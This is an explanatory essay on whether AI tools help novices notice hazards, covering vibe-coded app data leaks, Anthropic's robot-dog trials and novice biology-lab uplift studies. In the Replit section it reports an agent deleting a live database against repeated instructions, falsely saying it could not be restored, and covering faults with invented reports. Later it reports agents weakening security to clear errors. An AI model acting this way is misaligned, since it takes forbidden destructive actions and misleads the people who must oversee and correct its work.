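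Jha and colleagues rank coding tools by what a person still has to approve. A programmer using autocomplete accepts or rejects each suggestion, while someone using an autonomous agent may approve only the finished app. A person who cannot read code has to judge that app by whether it works. In the *From Prompting to Verification* survey, only non-developers said they never checked AI-written code before using it, while about 45% of professionals said they always checked it. When something broke, less experienced people relied more on asking the AI again than on looking for the fault themselves.

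### Lovable and the missing access rules

Lovable is a Swedish platform that builds websites and apps from written descriptions. Many of these apps keep their data with a separate company, Supabase, and visitors' browsers contact the database directly. The database therefore needs rules about who may read or change which records, which are set through a feature called row-level security. An app without these rules can look normal because people can log in and see their own pages, but strangers may be able to read everyone's records.

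In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's rival Replit, describes noticing on 20 March 2025 that a site called Linkable exposed the email addresses of about 500 users. Linkable was built with Lovable and turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. The next day, Palmer and a colleague scanned 1,645 apps from Lovable's public showcase and found inadequate access rules in 170 of them (10.3%). Some exposed phone numbers, payment details or the keys to paid services. The scan covered only home pages, so it probably missed some exposed apps.

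Palmer reported the flaw to Lovable on 21 March, and the company acknowledged his email three days later. On 14 April another engineer independently found the same flaw and posted about the home addresses and personal debts he could see. Lovable added a security scan ten days later, but Palmer found that it checked only whether an app had access rules, not whether they worked, so passing the scan could make a builder more confident without making the app safer. On 29 May, ten weeks after his first report, Palmer published the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

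The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* records that Lovable disputes the vulnerability report on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Yet Albergotti's *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (2025) reports that in April the company had told users that sites built with its service were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". The company also suggested a human security review for sensitive data. A novice would have to recognise which data were sensitive and find somebody competent to do the review to follow that advice.

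Palmer suspected that many builders did not know their data were exposed, but he did not survey them. Inexperience cannot be the whole explanation, because outsiders could still read and alter Linkable's records in late May, even though Palmer says a Lovable employee maintained it.

### Replit and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software events company SaaStr, used Replit's AI agent to build an app for his company. He built a first prototype in a few hours and called publishing an app a "pure dopamine hit", according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). More than 100 hours into the work, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

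Professional teams usually keep test data and live data in separate databases so that a mistake in one cannot damage the other. Replit used the same database for both, and SaaStr admits in its account of the incident that it had never thought this possible. Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes, but the agent was still able to delete the data, so his instruction alone could not prevent it.

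Lemkin himself noticed that the records were gone. The agent told him it could not restore them, and he believed it. A day or so later he tried the rollback function anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. Relying too much on the agent's answer could therefore have made a recoverable loss permanent. Lemkin had also complained that the agent covered up faults with invented data and reports, which would be much harder to notice than an empty database.

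Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said on 20 July that such a deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", NDTV reported. He promised a refund and an investigation, and said that Replit had started separating test and live databases automatically. The company also announced a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but thought users still could not enforce a freeze on the code.

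### Moltbook and three hours of repairs

Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and comment, attracted wide attention in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. The site worked well enough to register 1.5 million agents belonging to about 17,000 people. Researchers at the security company Wiz browsed it as ordinary visitors and found within minutes that its database lacked the same kind of access rules that were missing from the Lovable apps.

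According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could read the agents' login credentials, about 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages, and could edit every post on the site. Some messages contained keys to other companies' services, so one missing protection also put accounts on those services at risk.

Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The first fix came at 23:29 and protected three of the database's tables. Wiz then found more exposed tables. It next discovered that outsiders could still edit posts and, once that was fixed, found more exposed data. The fourth and final fix came at 01:00, a little over three hours after first contact. The last two fixes each took less than 15 minutes once Wiz had identified the problem. The maintainer could evidently make the repairs quickly with an expert's help, but needed the expert to find out that the earlier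 ones were incomplete.

Neither Lemkin nor Schlicht was a typical beginner. Lemkin ran a business for software companies, and Schlicht said he had a vision for the site's technical architecture. The incidents are better evidence of the danger of publishing code that nobody has read than of the effect of the builder's skill.

### How common the flaws are

Lovable reported more than 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026, so a few famous failures are weak evidence about the typical app. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited a much broader sample in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They started with 74,800 public code repositories with traces of Lovable or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They kept 9,041 apps in which AI had written the first version and at least 90% of both the changes and the lines of code. Of these, 984 were web apps live on the internet, and the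 researchers audited a random 200 of those.

Deng and colleagues used four combinations of AI tools and security instructions to search the code of all 200 apps, which produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. They merged duplicates, tested whether the remaining flaws were real, and counted a flaw only if two researchers independently agreed. They confirmed 1,186 flaws and rated about two thirds of them high or critical in severity. At least one confirmed flaw was present in 182 of the apps (91%). Failures of access control, the main problem at Lovable and Moltbook, affected 64% of the apps. That share is far above Palmer's 10%, but his scan looked for one kind of failure from the outside, while Deng and colleagues examined the code.

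More than half of the flaws broke a security rule that the user's request had not mentioned, such as checking on the server that a person is entitled to see a record. Another 100 appeared when the agent fixed a visible error by weakening a protection. In one app, it got around a login error by adding a second login with a fixed password. This is similar to bypassing a heater's thermal cut-out to get the heater working again. A further 72 flaws depended on a safety step that the agent had left to the user. One user published backup files containing customers' details because nobody had excluded them from the public repository.

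The 91% figure does not show how much danger AI added, because the researchers did not audit human-written apps in the same way. They cite an industry figure that under 4% of apps have broken access control, but warn against a direct comparison because the methods differ so much. They also selected apps by how much of the code AI had written, and did not compare builders by skill. The 90% threshold would have excluded an app whose owner had found the faults and rewritten a good part of the code by hand.

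The security company Red Access made a larger but less informative count. It found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other files made with four platforms, and said that about 5,000 (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Some platforms made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Axios confirmed several exposures, including unredacted customer service conversations and a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. Two of the platforms objected that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to check its findings, and one said that the owners of two apps had made them public on purpose. A scan often cannot show whether an owner meant an app to be public.

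### Professionals, defaults and automatic checks

Professionals get this wrong too, as defenders of these platforms can fairly reply. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Albergotti that the odds of safely letting users connect directly to a database were "extremely low". In the Copilot trial, no professional's Gmail program was fully secure, with or without AI. Professionals also run the platforms, and The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes a later fault in Lovable itself.

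If even experts forget access rules, it makes sense for platforms to build in protections that also cover builders who have never heard of those rules. Replit's documentation now describes separate test and live databases, and for most apps the agent reads live data through a copy it cannot change. This setup would have protected Lemkin's records whether or not the agent obeyed him.

Other safeguards depend on someone using them properly. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which tests AI models on building complete web apps, gives them a Supabase tool that can warn of missing access rules, but they have to call it and act on the warning. Defaults can also change for the worse. Lovable made projects private by default in December 2025, but according to Breached.company it accidentally restored access to the chats of public projects two months later. The Next Web reports that another platform, Bolt.new,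 ships with row-level security switched off.

Some of the best evidence on remedies comes from a second experiment by Deng and colleagues. They took 70 of the flaws they had found, restored each app's code to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked a coding agent to do the same job again. They repeated each job three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total. The standard condition used a mid-range 2026 OpenAI model and a short request of the kind a non-expert might write.

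| Change from the standard condition | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the app should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
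| Stronger model | 26.2% |

Asking for a production-ready app, which a novice could easily do, more than halved the rate. A detailed technical request made the results worse, apparently because the agent followed it more literally and used less of its own judgement. General requests for good code or a self-review made little difference. Results also varied between identical runs, so a request that produced a safe app once may not do so again.

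In 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent's log showed that it had recognised the risk. It often left a comment or recommendation instead of fixing the problem. An AI model can therefore recognise a hazard and still fail to inform the novice who needs to know about it, because someone who never opens the code will not see a warning written there.

In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, two coding agents each built 100 specified web apps twice, once with a paragraph listing security requirements and once without it. Adding the paragraph cut the average number of problems reported by automatic scanners from about 20 to 13.5 per app. The total number of serious findings in the apps' own code fell from 103 to 54.

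The same paragraph roughly doubled the number of outside software packages that the apps used, and serious warnings about those packages rose from 198 to 344. Most of the new warnings came from a few packages that the agents chose to meet the requirements, though safer alternatives existed. The agents also added login features to many apps that had no users. The study counted scanner findings without confirming that anyone could exploit them, so the one-third reduction may not reflect an equal reduction in danger.

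Both experiments changed what the agent was told and involved no novices, whereas a safe default changes what the platform does for everyone. The Copilot trial provides more direct evidence for defaults, since nearly all the developers kept the certificate check that was on by default but none added the missing one. None of these studies compared apps built before and after each platform changed its defaults, which would be needed to establish how much the new defaults help.

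### Why software leaves a better record than a heater

These apps provide an unusually clear record of unsafe configurations because outsiders can inspect them. An exposed app stays on the internet, often with its code and full change history public, and a researcher can test hundreds without visiting their owners. Palmer knew how many apps were tested, and so could report a rate as well as a list of failures. Such rates measure missing protections, not how many people had their data stolen, and they count an exposed holiday planner the same as an exposed hospital app.

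Nobody can scan homes remotely for heaters with a bypassed safety cut-out. An owner who does not recognise the fault is unlikely to report it, and outsiders may not see the wiring until after a fire. One advantage is that strangers cannot search for faulty heaters and attack them, as they can with apps.

Software mistakes are often easier to undo than physical damage, which cannot be rolled back. Lemkin got his records back, and Moltbook secured its database in an evening. Leaked data are an exception, because a new access rule cannot retrieve copies that someone has already taken. A platform can also change a default for every new app at once, whereas someone has to find and open each badly repaired heater.

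## Two teams programming a robot dog

A robot's program is as easy to edit as a website, but a mistake in it can send a heavy machine across a room. In August 2025, Anthropic asked eight of its researchers and engineers to program robot dogs and let half of them use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude got more done in less time, and that its robot nearly ran into the other team.

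None of the eight participants had much experience with robots, though all of them used Claude every day. Anthropic randomly assigned four of them to Team Claude, while the other four could use only the internet and each other's help. Both teams worked in the same warehouse for a day, each with its own Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. The goal was to get the robot to bring a beach ball back to a patch of artificial grass.

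The day had three stages. The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's handheld controller to get a feel for it. Then, without the controller, they had to connect their own computers to the robot, read data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser light), and write a program for driving it. Finally, they had to program the robot to find and fetch the ball without anyone steering.

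Team Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. Team Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Neither team completed the last task, although Team Claude's robot could find the ball, walk up to it and push it around.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There are several ways to do this, and some of the many web pages describing them are wrong. The team without Claude believed one of the wrong pages, discarded the easiest method and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave them a hint. The team with Claude avoided the bad pages. In the Stanford security trial, by contrast, web searches had turned up warnings that the assistant left out. The robot dog result gives some support to the view that a model can bring a novice the right knowledge in time, but that knowledge was about how to get the robot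 working, not what could go wrong once it moved.

Anthropic expects that the gap between the teams would be smaller among people who are less used to AI. The four people without Claude had lost a tool they used daily, and some of them felt their coding had become less sharp since they started using it.

### Five metres of floor

While the team without Claude was still trying to connect, Team Claude ran a program that Claude had largely written, with an instruction to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds. This would have taken the robot five metres, but the other team's table was closer than that. The robot headed for the people sitting there, and the event's organiser grabbed it and switched it off before it hit anything.

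Anthropic calls this a human error of arithmetic. The multiplication is trivial, but the team didn't think to do it and compare the answer with the space in the room. Neither number was wrong in itself, and the same program would have been harmless in an empty warehouse. Someone who didn't know where the table stood could have checked every line of the code, or had Claude check it, and found no fault.

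A person who knew the robot would probably have checked how much clear floor it had. Unitree tells Go2 users to keep the robot at least two metres from obstacles and crowds, and to learn the emergency braking method before they start. With that margin, a five-metre run needs seven metres of clear floor. If the table was four metres away, the robot should have stopped after two metres, or two seconds at that speed. It would have reached the table after four seconds. The two-metre rule is short, so a chatbot could easily have passed it on. Anthropic does not say whether Claude mentioned the rule or whether anyone on the team asked about it.

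The Go2 can also detect and avoid objects in front of it, and according to Unitree this function is on by default when the robot starts. Anthropic does not explain why the function failed to stop the run. The team may have switched it off, or it may not have applied to commands from the team's own program. In either case, the robot was already in an unsafe configuration when the team made the arithmetic mistake and typed the number five. It is also possible that the robot would have stopped by itself at the last moment.

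Even the rescue went against the usual advice. Unitree tells users not to touch the robot with their hands once it is on. NExT Lab's *Operational Health & Safety*, a set of rules for people who use a robot dog at the University of Melbourne, forbids physically restraining it and directs them to the emergency stop on the controller. Grabbing the robot worked, but it put the organiser's hands close to joints that can pinch, and it suggests that nobody had the emergency stop ready.

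The collision would more likely have caused a bruise or a broken laptop than a serious injury. NExT Lab says its robot weighs 15 kg. If Anthropic's weighed about the same, its energy at one metre per second was ½ × 15 × 1² = 7.5 joules, roughly that of the same robot dropped from five centimetres. But energy grows with the square of speed. At the Go2's top speed of five metres per second, the robot would have had 25 times as much energy and travelled 25 metres in five seconds.

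### A team that could not have had the accident

The team with Claude had one near-miss and the team without Claude had none, but the two teams were not equally exposed to the risk. When the near-miss happened, the other team's program could not move its robot, so a programming mistake could not have sent the robot towards a table. That team's count would have been zero however careful or careless its members were.

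An example with invented numbers shows how much this can distort a comparison. If each programmed run independently has a probability *p* of going wrong in this way, the chance of at least one such event in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Invented case | Programmed runs | Risk per run | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with AI | 20 | 1 in 20 | 64% |
| Team without AI, before connecting | 0 | any | 0% |
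| Team without AI, by evening | 5 | 1 in 20 | 23% |
| Same team, twice as careless | 5 | 1 in 10 | 41% |

In the last row, the team without AI is twice as likely to make the mistake on each run, but less likely to have made it by the end of the day because it does fewer runs. Someone who counted only accidents would conclude that the team with AI was more dangerous, even though it was more careful on each run.

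As with the repaired heaters, whether to use total accidents or accidents per run depends on the question. Claude got Team Claude's robot moving early, so its effect includes any accidents in the extra runs this allowed. Judging hazard awareness, however, requires the number of accidents per run, and Anthropic did not publish the number of runs for either team.

Even a count of runs would not have made the comparison reliable, because there was only one near-miss. If the teams were equally careful and equally active, there was a 50% chance that it would happen to Team Claude. There were also only two teams, and four colleagues who share a robot and a plan are closer to one observation than to four, so random assignment could do little to even out differences in temperament or luck. The near-miss shows that a capable team with AI assistance can overlook a simple physical hazard, but it cannot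 show that Claude made the team more likely to do so.

Once the team without Claude had a working link later in the day, its members took particular delight in the robot's built-in acrobatics. The robots danced, stood on their hind legs and did backflips, which startled many onlookers. Anthropic describes this as fun, and it probably was, but the episode gives no reason to think that the people working without AI were more cautious.

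Nobody set out to measure any of this, and Anthropic's account opens with the near-miss as an anecdote. The company recorded everything the participants said, then used Claude to count words that expressed emotion or confusion and to estimate how many questions each team asked. Recordings like these might also have shown how often each team set its robot moving and how often somebody had to stop it.

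### What the teams noticed and missed

Other details from the day give some idea of how well the teams understood what they had built.

One task was to plot the robot's position as it moved. Several members of Team Claude worked on different methods at once, and one of them had almost solved it, but the coordinates were flipped. The team could see that the plot was wrong. Instead of flipping the coordinates back, they switched to another member's method, failed with it, and returned to fix the first one. With an AI model to write the code, starting again had become easy enough to be an alternative to finding the fault. They lost only time here, but in a program that steers the robot by its plotted position, flipped coordinates could send it the wrong way.

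The ball detector's failure was closer to a silent error. Team Claude's ball was green, so they trained a program to recognise green balls. It did well in testing, but they had not tested it on the artificial grass, which the task was certain to involve. The grass was also green, and when someone put the ball on it, the robot could not detect the ball at first. Anthropic attributes this to the people, who had defined the target too narrowly.

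Team Claude also wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, 10,309 lines compared with 1,136. Each member averaged more than 2,500 lines in a day when they were also operating a robot, so they are very unlikely to have read all of it closely. Anthropic considered some of the code a distraction, such as a second controller that one member built to take commands in plain English, including commands to do push-ups.

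Some of the extra code may have made the robot safer to drive. Once connected, the team without Claude finished its control program faster, but the program sent only occasional still images from the robot's camera. Team Claude's program took longer to write and streamed live video. Anthropic treats this difference as a matter of convenience, but at one metre per second, an operator who waits three seconds for the next image drives the robot three metres without seeing where it is going.

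Participants on both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better on a quiz about the robot's software library, which would fit the results of the Trio trial. The team without Claude also asked each other 44% more questions. Members of Team Claude each worked mainly with their own copy of the AI model, so teammates had fewer chances to ask how far the robot would travel in five seconds. The difference in questions is weak evidence, because the team without Claude may have asked more because it had trouble connecting to its robot.

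### Phase Two

By the following summer, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, had done the programming by itself in three trials, in a second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026). A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and let it go on to each new task. Before the original experiment, Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1, the model that Team Claude used, on the tasks alone. It got stuck connecting to the robot, much as the team without Claude did.

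| | Team without Claude | Team Claude | Opus 4.7 (average of three trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Those four and one more | not completed | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The comparison leaves out the tasks that involved driving the robot by hand. Opus 4.7 chose an outdated method for detecting the ball and worked around the method's shortcomings. Like the human teams, it could not get the robot to fetch the ball autonomously. It could position the robot behind the ball, but its attempts to knock the ball back were poorly controlled. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers managed to program this last step.

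In the first experiment, the people on Team Claude decided to send the robot forward for five seconds, which gave them a chance to consider how far it would go. In Phase Two, the researcher only had to approve or refuse commands. That can be a real safeguard, since someone who read the command, worked out how far the robot would go and looked at the table could have refused it. But the command does not include the distance to the table, and if it only starts a program, the speed and duration may be in a file the approver has not opened. The approver has to recognize the hazard, and has less time to do so when the model completes four tasks in under ten minutes. This is close to the job of Bainbridge's plant operators, and the research on complacency suggests that a long run of harmless commands would make people check the next one less carefully.

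Ilie and colleagues do not report how many commands the researcher approved or refused, or what the researcher looked for. They describe no speed limit, cleared floor or emergency stop. They refer to the near-miss only in a joke that AI models are moving even faster than the "runaway robodog". They mention no accidents, but the three trials lasted only about twelve minutes each, and the teams spent much of that time writing code. They also expect faster programming to let people start using their robots sooner, which would create more chances for an accident even if each run became somewhat safer.

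People still had to step in when AI models steered the robot themselves. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which one model walked a Go2 into a small bin and dragged the bin along, and another sent the robot charging at a glass door, until somebody stopped it.

Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, a study of AI-controlled drones, notes that programmers used to approve nearly every action of a coding agent, but within months were letting agents do long tasks with little intervention. It predicts similar pressure to supervise robots less once the models become reliable, because constant supervision will start to seem like a burden. A novice may feel that pressure sooner than an expert, having approved many commands without ever seeing a reason to refuse one.

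Some knowledge of hazards may move into the equipment instead. In August 2026 Anthropic began trials of the Model Hardware Standard, a common format that lets AI agents operate laboratory and factory devices. The owner of a device describes it in ordinary language, including facts that people used to keep in paper manuals or in their heads, and the software produces a file that lists what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. A speed limit would not have helped in the warehouse, where one metre per second was a reasonable speed and the danger came from the table's position.

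Somebody also has to know about a hazard before they can write it down, and has to recognise it when it appears in a form the file does not cover. When the biotechnology company Genentech tried the standard on protein samples, some samples foamed and caused errors. Its researchers had to guide Claude to see that these were physical failures and not software bugs. A novice supervising the same equipment might have let Claude keep debugging.

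## Ten beginners in a Los Alamos biology laboratory

A trained biologist can recognise foam in a sample as a physical failure partly because they have seen samples foam before. Researchers at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory in New Mexico, tested how far an AI model can make up for a lack of such experience. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, describes their pilot study, in which ten Los Alamos employees with no hands-on laboratory experience attempted a three-day biology experiment.

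The pilot grew out of a partnership with OpenAI, which supplied the models. OpenAI (2024) pointed out when announcing the plan that its earlier biology tests had asked only for written answers, and that people may be able to describe a laboratory technique but not perform it on real samples. AI can help a great deal with the written part. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts using AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a difficult experiment of non-experts using only the internet.

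The task at Los Alamos was to get a common laboratory bacterium to make a harmless protein, a precursor of insulin, from DNA the researchers supplied. Each day ended with a visible check, mainly of whether the bacteria had grown overnight. After the third day, a laboratory test showed whether the bacteria had made the protein.

The researchers randomly assigned five people to use only the internet and five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024. Participants could also have ChatGPT search the web and compile a report. The researchers tried to keep participants apart to prevent copying and to reflect the situation of a person working alone. Anyone who failed could try once more, and an expert helped people who got stuck.

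### One more success with ChatGPT

| | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, passed day 1 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| First attempt, passed day 2 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| First attempt, passed day 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Second attempt, completed | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Completed on either attempt | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final test found the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

ChatGPT's advantage looks largest on the first attempt, which three people completed with it and one without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, the same four people would have succeeded in either arm. Of the 210 ways to pick four people out of ten, 55 include at least three from the ChatGPT arm, so chance alone would produce a lead this large about a quarter of the time. On the final test the lead was three to two, the smallest possible when five people succeed.

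With five people per arm, the trial could hardly have settled whether ChatGPT helped. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. Even if everyone with ChatGPT had succeeded and everyone without it had failed, the usual two-sided test would have given a p-value of 2/252, or about 0.008, which is above that threshold.

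The researchers presented the pilot as a description of how people work with AI, not as a statistical test. *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), in Los Alamos National Laboratory's newsletter, made a stronger claim, that the findings show ways AI can improve novices' ability to carry out complex experiments, for good or ill. It did not mention the control group, in which two of the five members had produced the protein without ChatGPT.

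The control group's second attempts are also hard to interpret. According to the study's description of the experiment, participants who failed could repeat the whole three days. But in the results table, two control participants have no first-day result for their second attempt, so they apparently resumed on day two. One of them then made the protein. If resuming partway was easier than starting again, the control group's final count slightly overstates how well it did.

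The table also doesn't distinguish steps that people did alone from steps they did with the expert's help, and one group may have needed more of that help than the other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, so the internet-only group may have had some help from it.

### Bacteria that grew without the protein

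Seven people completed all three days, but the final test found no protein in samples from two of them, one in each arm. Both people had passed every earlier visible check and their bacteria had grown, but growth did not show that the bacteria were making the protein.

Both cases are consistent with a silent error, though the table gives no cause. The mistake may have happened early or during preparation of the sample for the final test. If it happened during preparation, the bacteria may have been making the protein all along. If the study had ended with the visible checks, the result would have been seven successes instead of five.

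The control participant had failed on the first day and started over. The participant with ChatGPT had passed every check on the first attempt, so no visible failure had occurred that might have prompted a closer look. This resembles the Trio trial, in which programmers with AI encountered fewer errors while coding and later scored lower on the quiz. Two people are too few to show a pattern, though. Of the finished experiments, one in three had silently failed without ChatGPT and one in four with it, and these proportions are too close to suggest a difference.

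Eight of the nine visible failures happened on the second day. Nobody who reached the third day failed its check. A beginner would naturally take that as a sign that the hard part was over, but for two of the seven, that would have been wrong. They lost a few days' work. Missing a protein is also different from missing a danger, so these cases are evidence more about checking results than about hazard awareness.

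### A button that did not exist

OpenAI had expected vision and voice to be especially useful to beginners, who could point a camera at equipment they couldn't name and ask about it. While developing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that handles video and speech as well as text. Volunteers had trouble positioning the camera, found the voice annoying and complained that the model interrupted them with questions.

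It also repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers called this the "red-button problem". They then switched to ChatGPT o1, which seemed to resolve it.

Yet when they discuss the study's lessons, they write that volunteers "in the AI group" encountered invented details about the equipment, which caused substantial confusion. The published account doesn't make clear which volunteers this describes. It may be those in the early sessions, since they complain about the multimodal version in a nearby passage. But "the AI group" would more naturally mean the five people in the final comparison, in which case the switch only partly solved the problem.

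A volunteer could see that the machine had no red button and conclude that something was wrong with the instruction. If the model had instead invented a wrong setting for a dial that did exist, the volunteer could have followed the instruction without noticing the error. The errors that confused people are therefore probably the easier ones to catch, and observers who rely on confusion to find errors will tend to miss the others.

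A person who has caught the error still has to decide what to do next. In Rasmussen's scheme, the person no longer has a rule to follow and must reason from an understanding of the machine, which a beginner does not have. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that such moments can waste hours and make "unsafe improvisation" more likely. A confused beginner might plausibly improvise this way, but the commentary gives no case in which anyone did.

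The researchers mention, as one remedy, that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, partly because some people might misuse biology. If a model refused, an honest beginner would not be told to press buttons the model had made up, but would also lose any correct instructions and warnings. Whether the beginner was safer would depend on whether they then read the manual or guessed.

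Newer models are much better at this kind of help. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on photographs paired with questions a beginner might ask, such as whether a sample is contaminated or what an instrument reading means. In mid-2025 models outperformed experts on these questions for the first time, though a model can only interpret a photograph if the beginner thinks to take one. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mid-2025 models made when advising beginners in a larger trial.

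Generated video is less reliable. *LabInstruct* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had eight video models generate demonstrations of 204 short laboratory tasks, each from an image of a real workspace and a written instruction. The models scored 83 to 99 out of 100 for keeping objects consistent, but only 36 to 69 for showing the right actions in the right order. The best overall score, which penalises missing essential steps, was 46.

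Between 2% and 13% of the videos showed something clearly unsafe, depending on the model and the length of the task, even though Fu and colleagues had excluded unsafe procedures from the recordings they used to build the tasks. These figures are approximate because an AI model scored the videos from four frames per second. A missing precaution in a convincing video is more like the wrong dial setting than the red button, because a beginner would see nothing out of place.

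### Advice for later studies

The Los Alamos researchers advise anyone repeating such an experiment to use materials that are harmless even if the procedure fails. Somebody should watch participants directly throughout, both to keep them safe and to collect data. Ideally, several observers would take notes independently to reduce the effect of one person's bias or inattention. Observers also need clear rules about when to step in for safety and how to avoid influencing the results the rest of the time.

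The researchers want a record of whether the person finished each stage and of the number and type of mistakes they made, such as misusing a chemical. With such a record, it might have been possible to tell which step led to the two missing proteins. The record would also capture some behaviour that matters for safety, since a person who picks up the wrong bottle in a harmless experiment could do the same in a dangerous one.

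One person's mistake in a shared laboratory can affect other people's results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of a participant who contaminates a laboratory hood, a ventilated work cabinet, and so spoils the samples of people who use it later. Unless an observer had seen the original mistake, anyone counting spoiled samples would attribute it to the wrong people, possibly in the wrong arm of the study.

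The researchers suggest a rule of thumb for sizing the AI group, which is to take the inverse of the chance that a determined wrongdoer gives up on the AI after a recent failure. If that chance is 1%, the group should have about 100 people. Group size also affects whether rare mistakes appear. If one person in 100 makes a certain mistake, a group of 100 has a 63% chance of including someone who makes it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), while a group of five has a 5% chance. Even if all five people in one arm had avoided a particular mistake, the true rate could have been as high as 45%, since at that rate five people would all avoid it about 5% of the time (0.55⁵).

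Studies this large take months, and models change in the meantime. The researchers therefore suggest running one or a few big experiments to find exactly where AI helps, then building simulated tests of those points for each new model. Such tests could cover problems like invented buttons, but only if the original experiment had revealed them.

### What a harmless task leaves out

The protections that make such a study ethical also greatly limit what it can show about hazard awareness. A participant who handles harmless bacteria casually may be unaware of the dangers of laboratory work or may have judged correctly that there is little to fear, and the behaviour looks the same in both cases.

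When an observer steps in to prevent an accident, nobody learns whether the participant would have stopped in time. The same was true when the organiser grabbed the robot dog. Interventions can be counted as near-misses, which is one reason to set the rules for intervening beforehand. Otherwise a nervous observer will record more near-misses than a relaxed one, even if the participants behave the same way. Participants may also take more risks when they can see that somebody is there to stop them.

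Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, face a similar difficulty in studying deliberate misuse. They accept that researchers must use safe substitutes for dangerous tasks, but note that performance on a substitute does not always predict performance on the real task. They propose describing many tasks on common scales and measuring how similar they are. A substitute would have to predict results on similar tasks, for example with an R² above 0.25, before researchers used it to draw conclusions about less similar ones.

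R² is the share of the variation in results that a prediction accounts for, so a substitute could pass this test and leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. The approach could still usefully show that some harmless tasks poorly predict results even on other harmless tasks. But for a serious hazard, the last comparison would put beginners in real danger, and no ethics board should approve that.

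A comparison with experts would have shown which bad instructions an experienced biologist rejects at once. In the original plans, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) described an evaluation of experts and OpenAI described one of both experts and novices, but the published pilot had only beginners.

Safety training creates another conflict of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the larger trial, gave all 153 participants safety training before assigning them to an arm. Any responsible laboratory would do the same, but the training supplied some of the knowledge that a beginner at home with a chatbot would lack.

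## An eight-week laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the progress 153 beginners made in a laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, half of them with AI and half without. After safety training, they worked largely on their own. They had a fully equipped laboratory, a list of goals and an inventory that mixed the materials they needed with others they didn't. Nobody told them which materials to use or how the machines worked.

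By early 2025, AI models were outscoring biologists on written tests, and biosecurity researchers worried that the models might enable an untrained person to do the laboratory work involved in building a virus. Active Site, a nonprofit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial to find out whether they would. It based the tasks on that work but used low-risk materials.

### How the trial worked

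Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Most (81%) were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half studied a biological subject, so many were new to laboratory work but not to biology.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The models ran without the extra filters that normally block answers about dangerous biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. For the internet-only group, the network blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read online forums but not post on them, so they could not ask an experienced biologist for advice. At Los Alamos, by contrast, an expert had helped people who got stuck.

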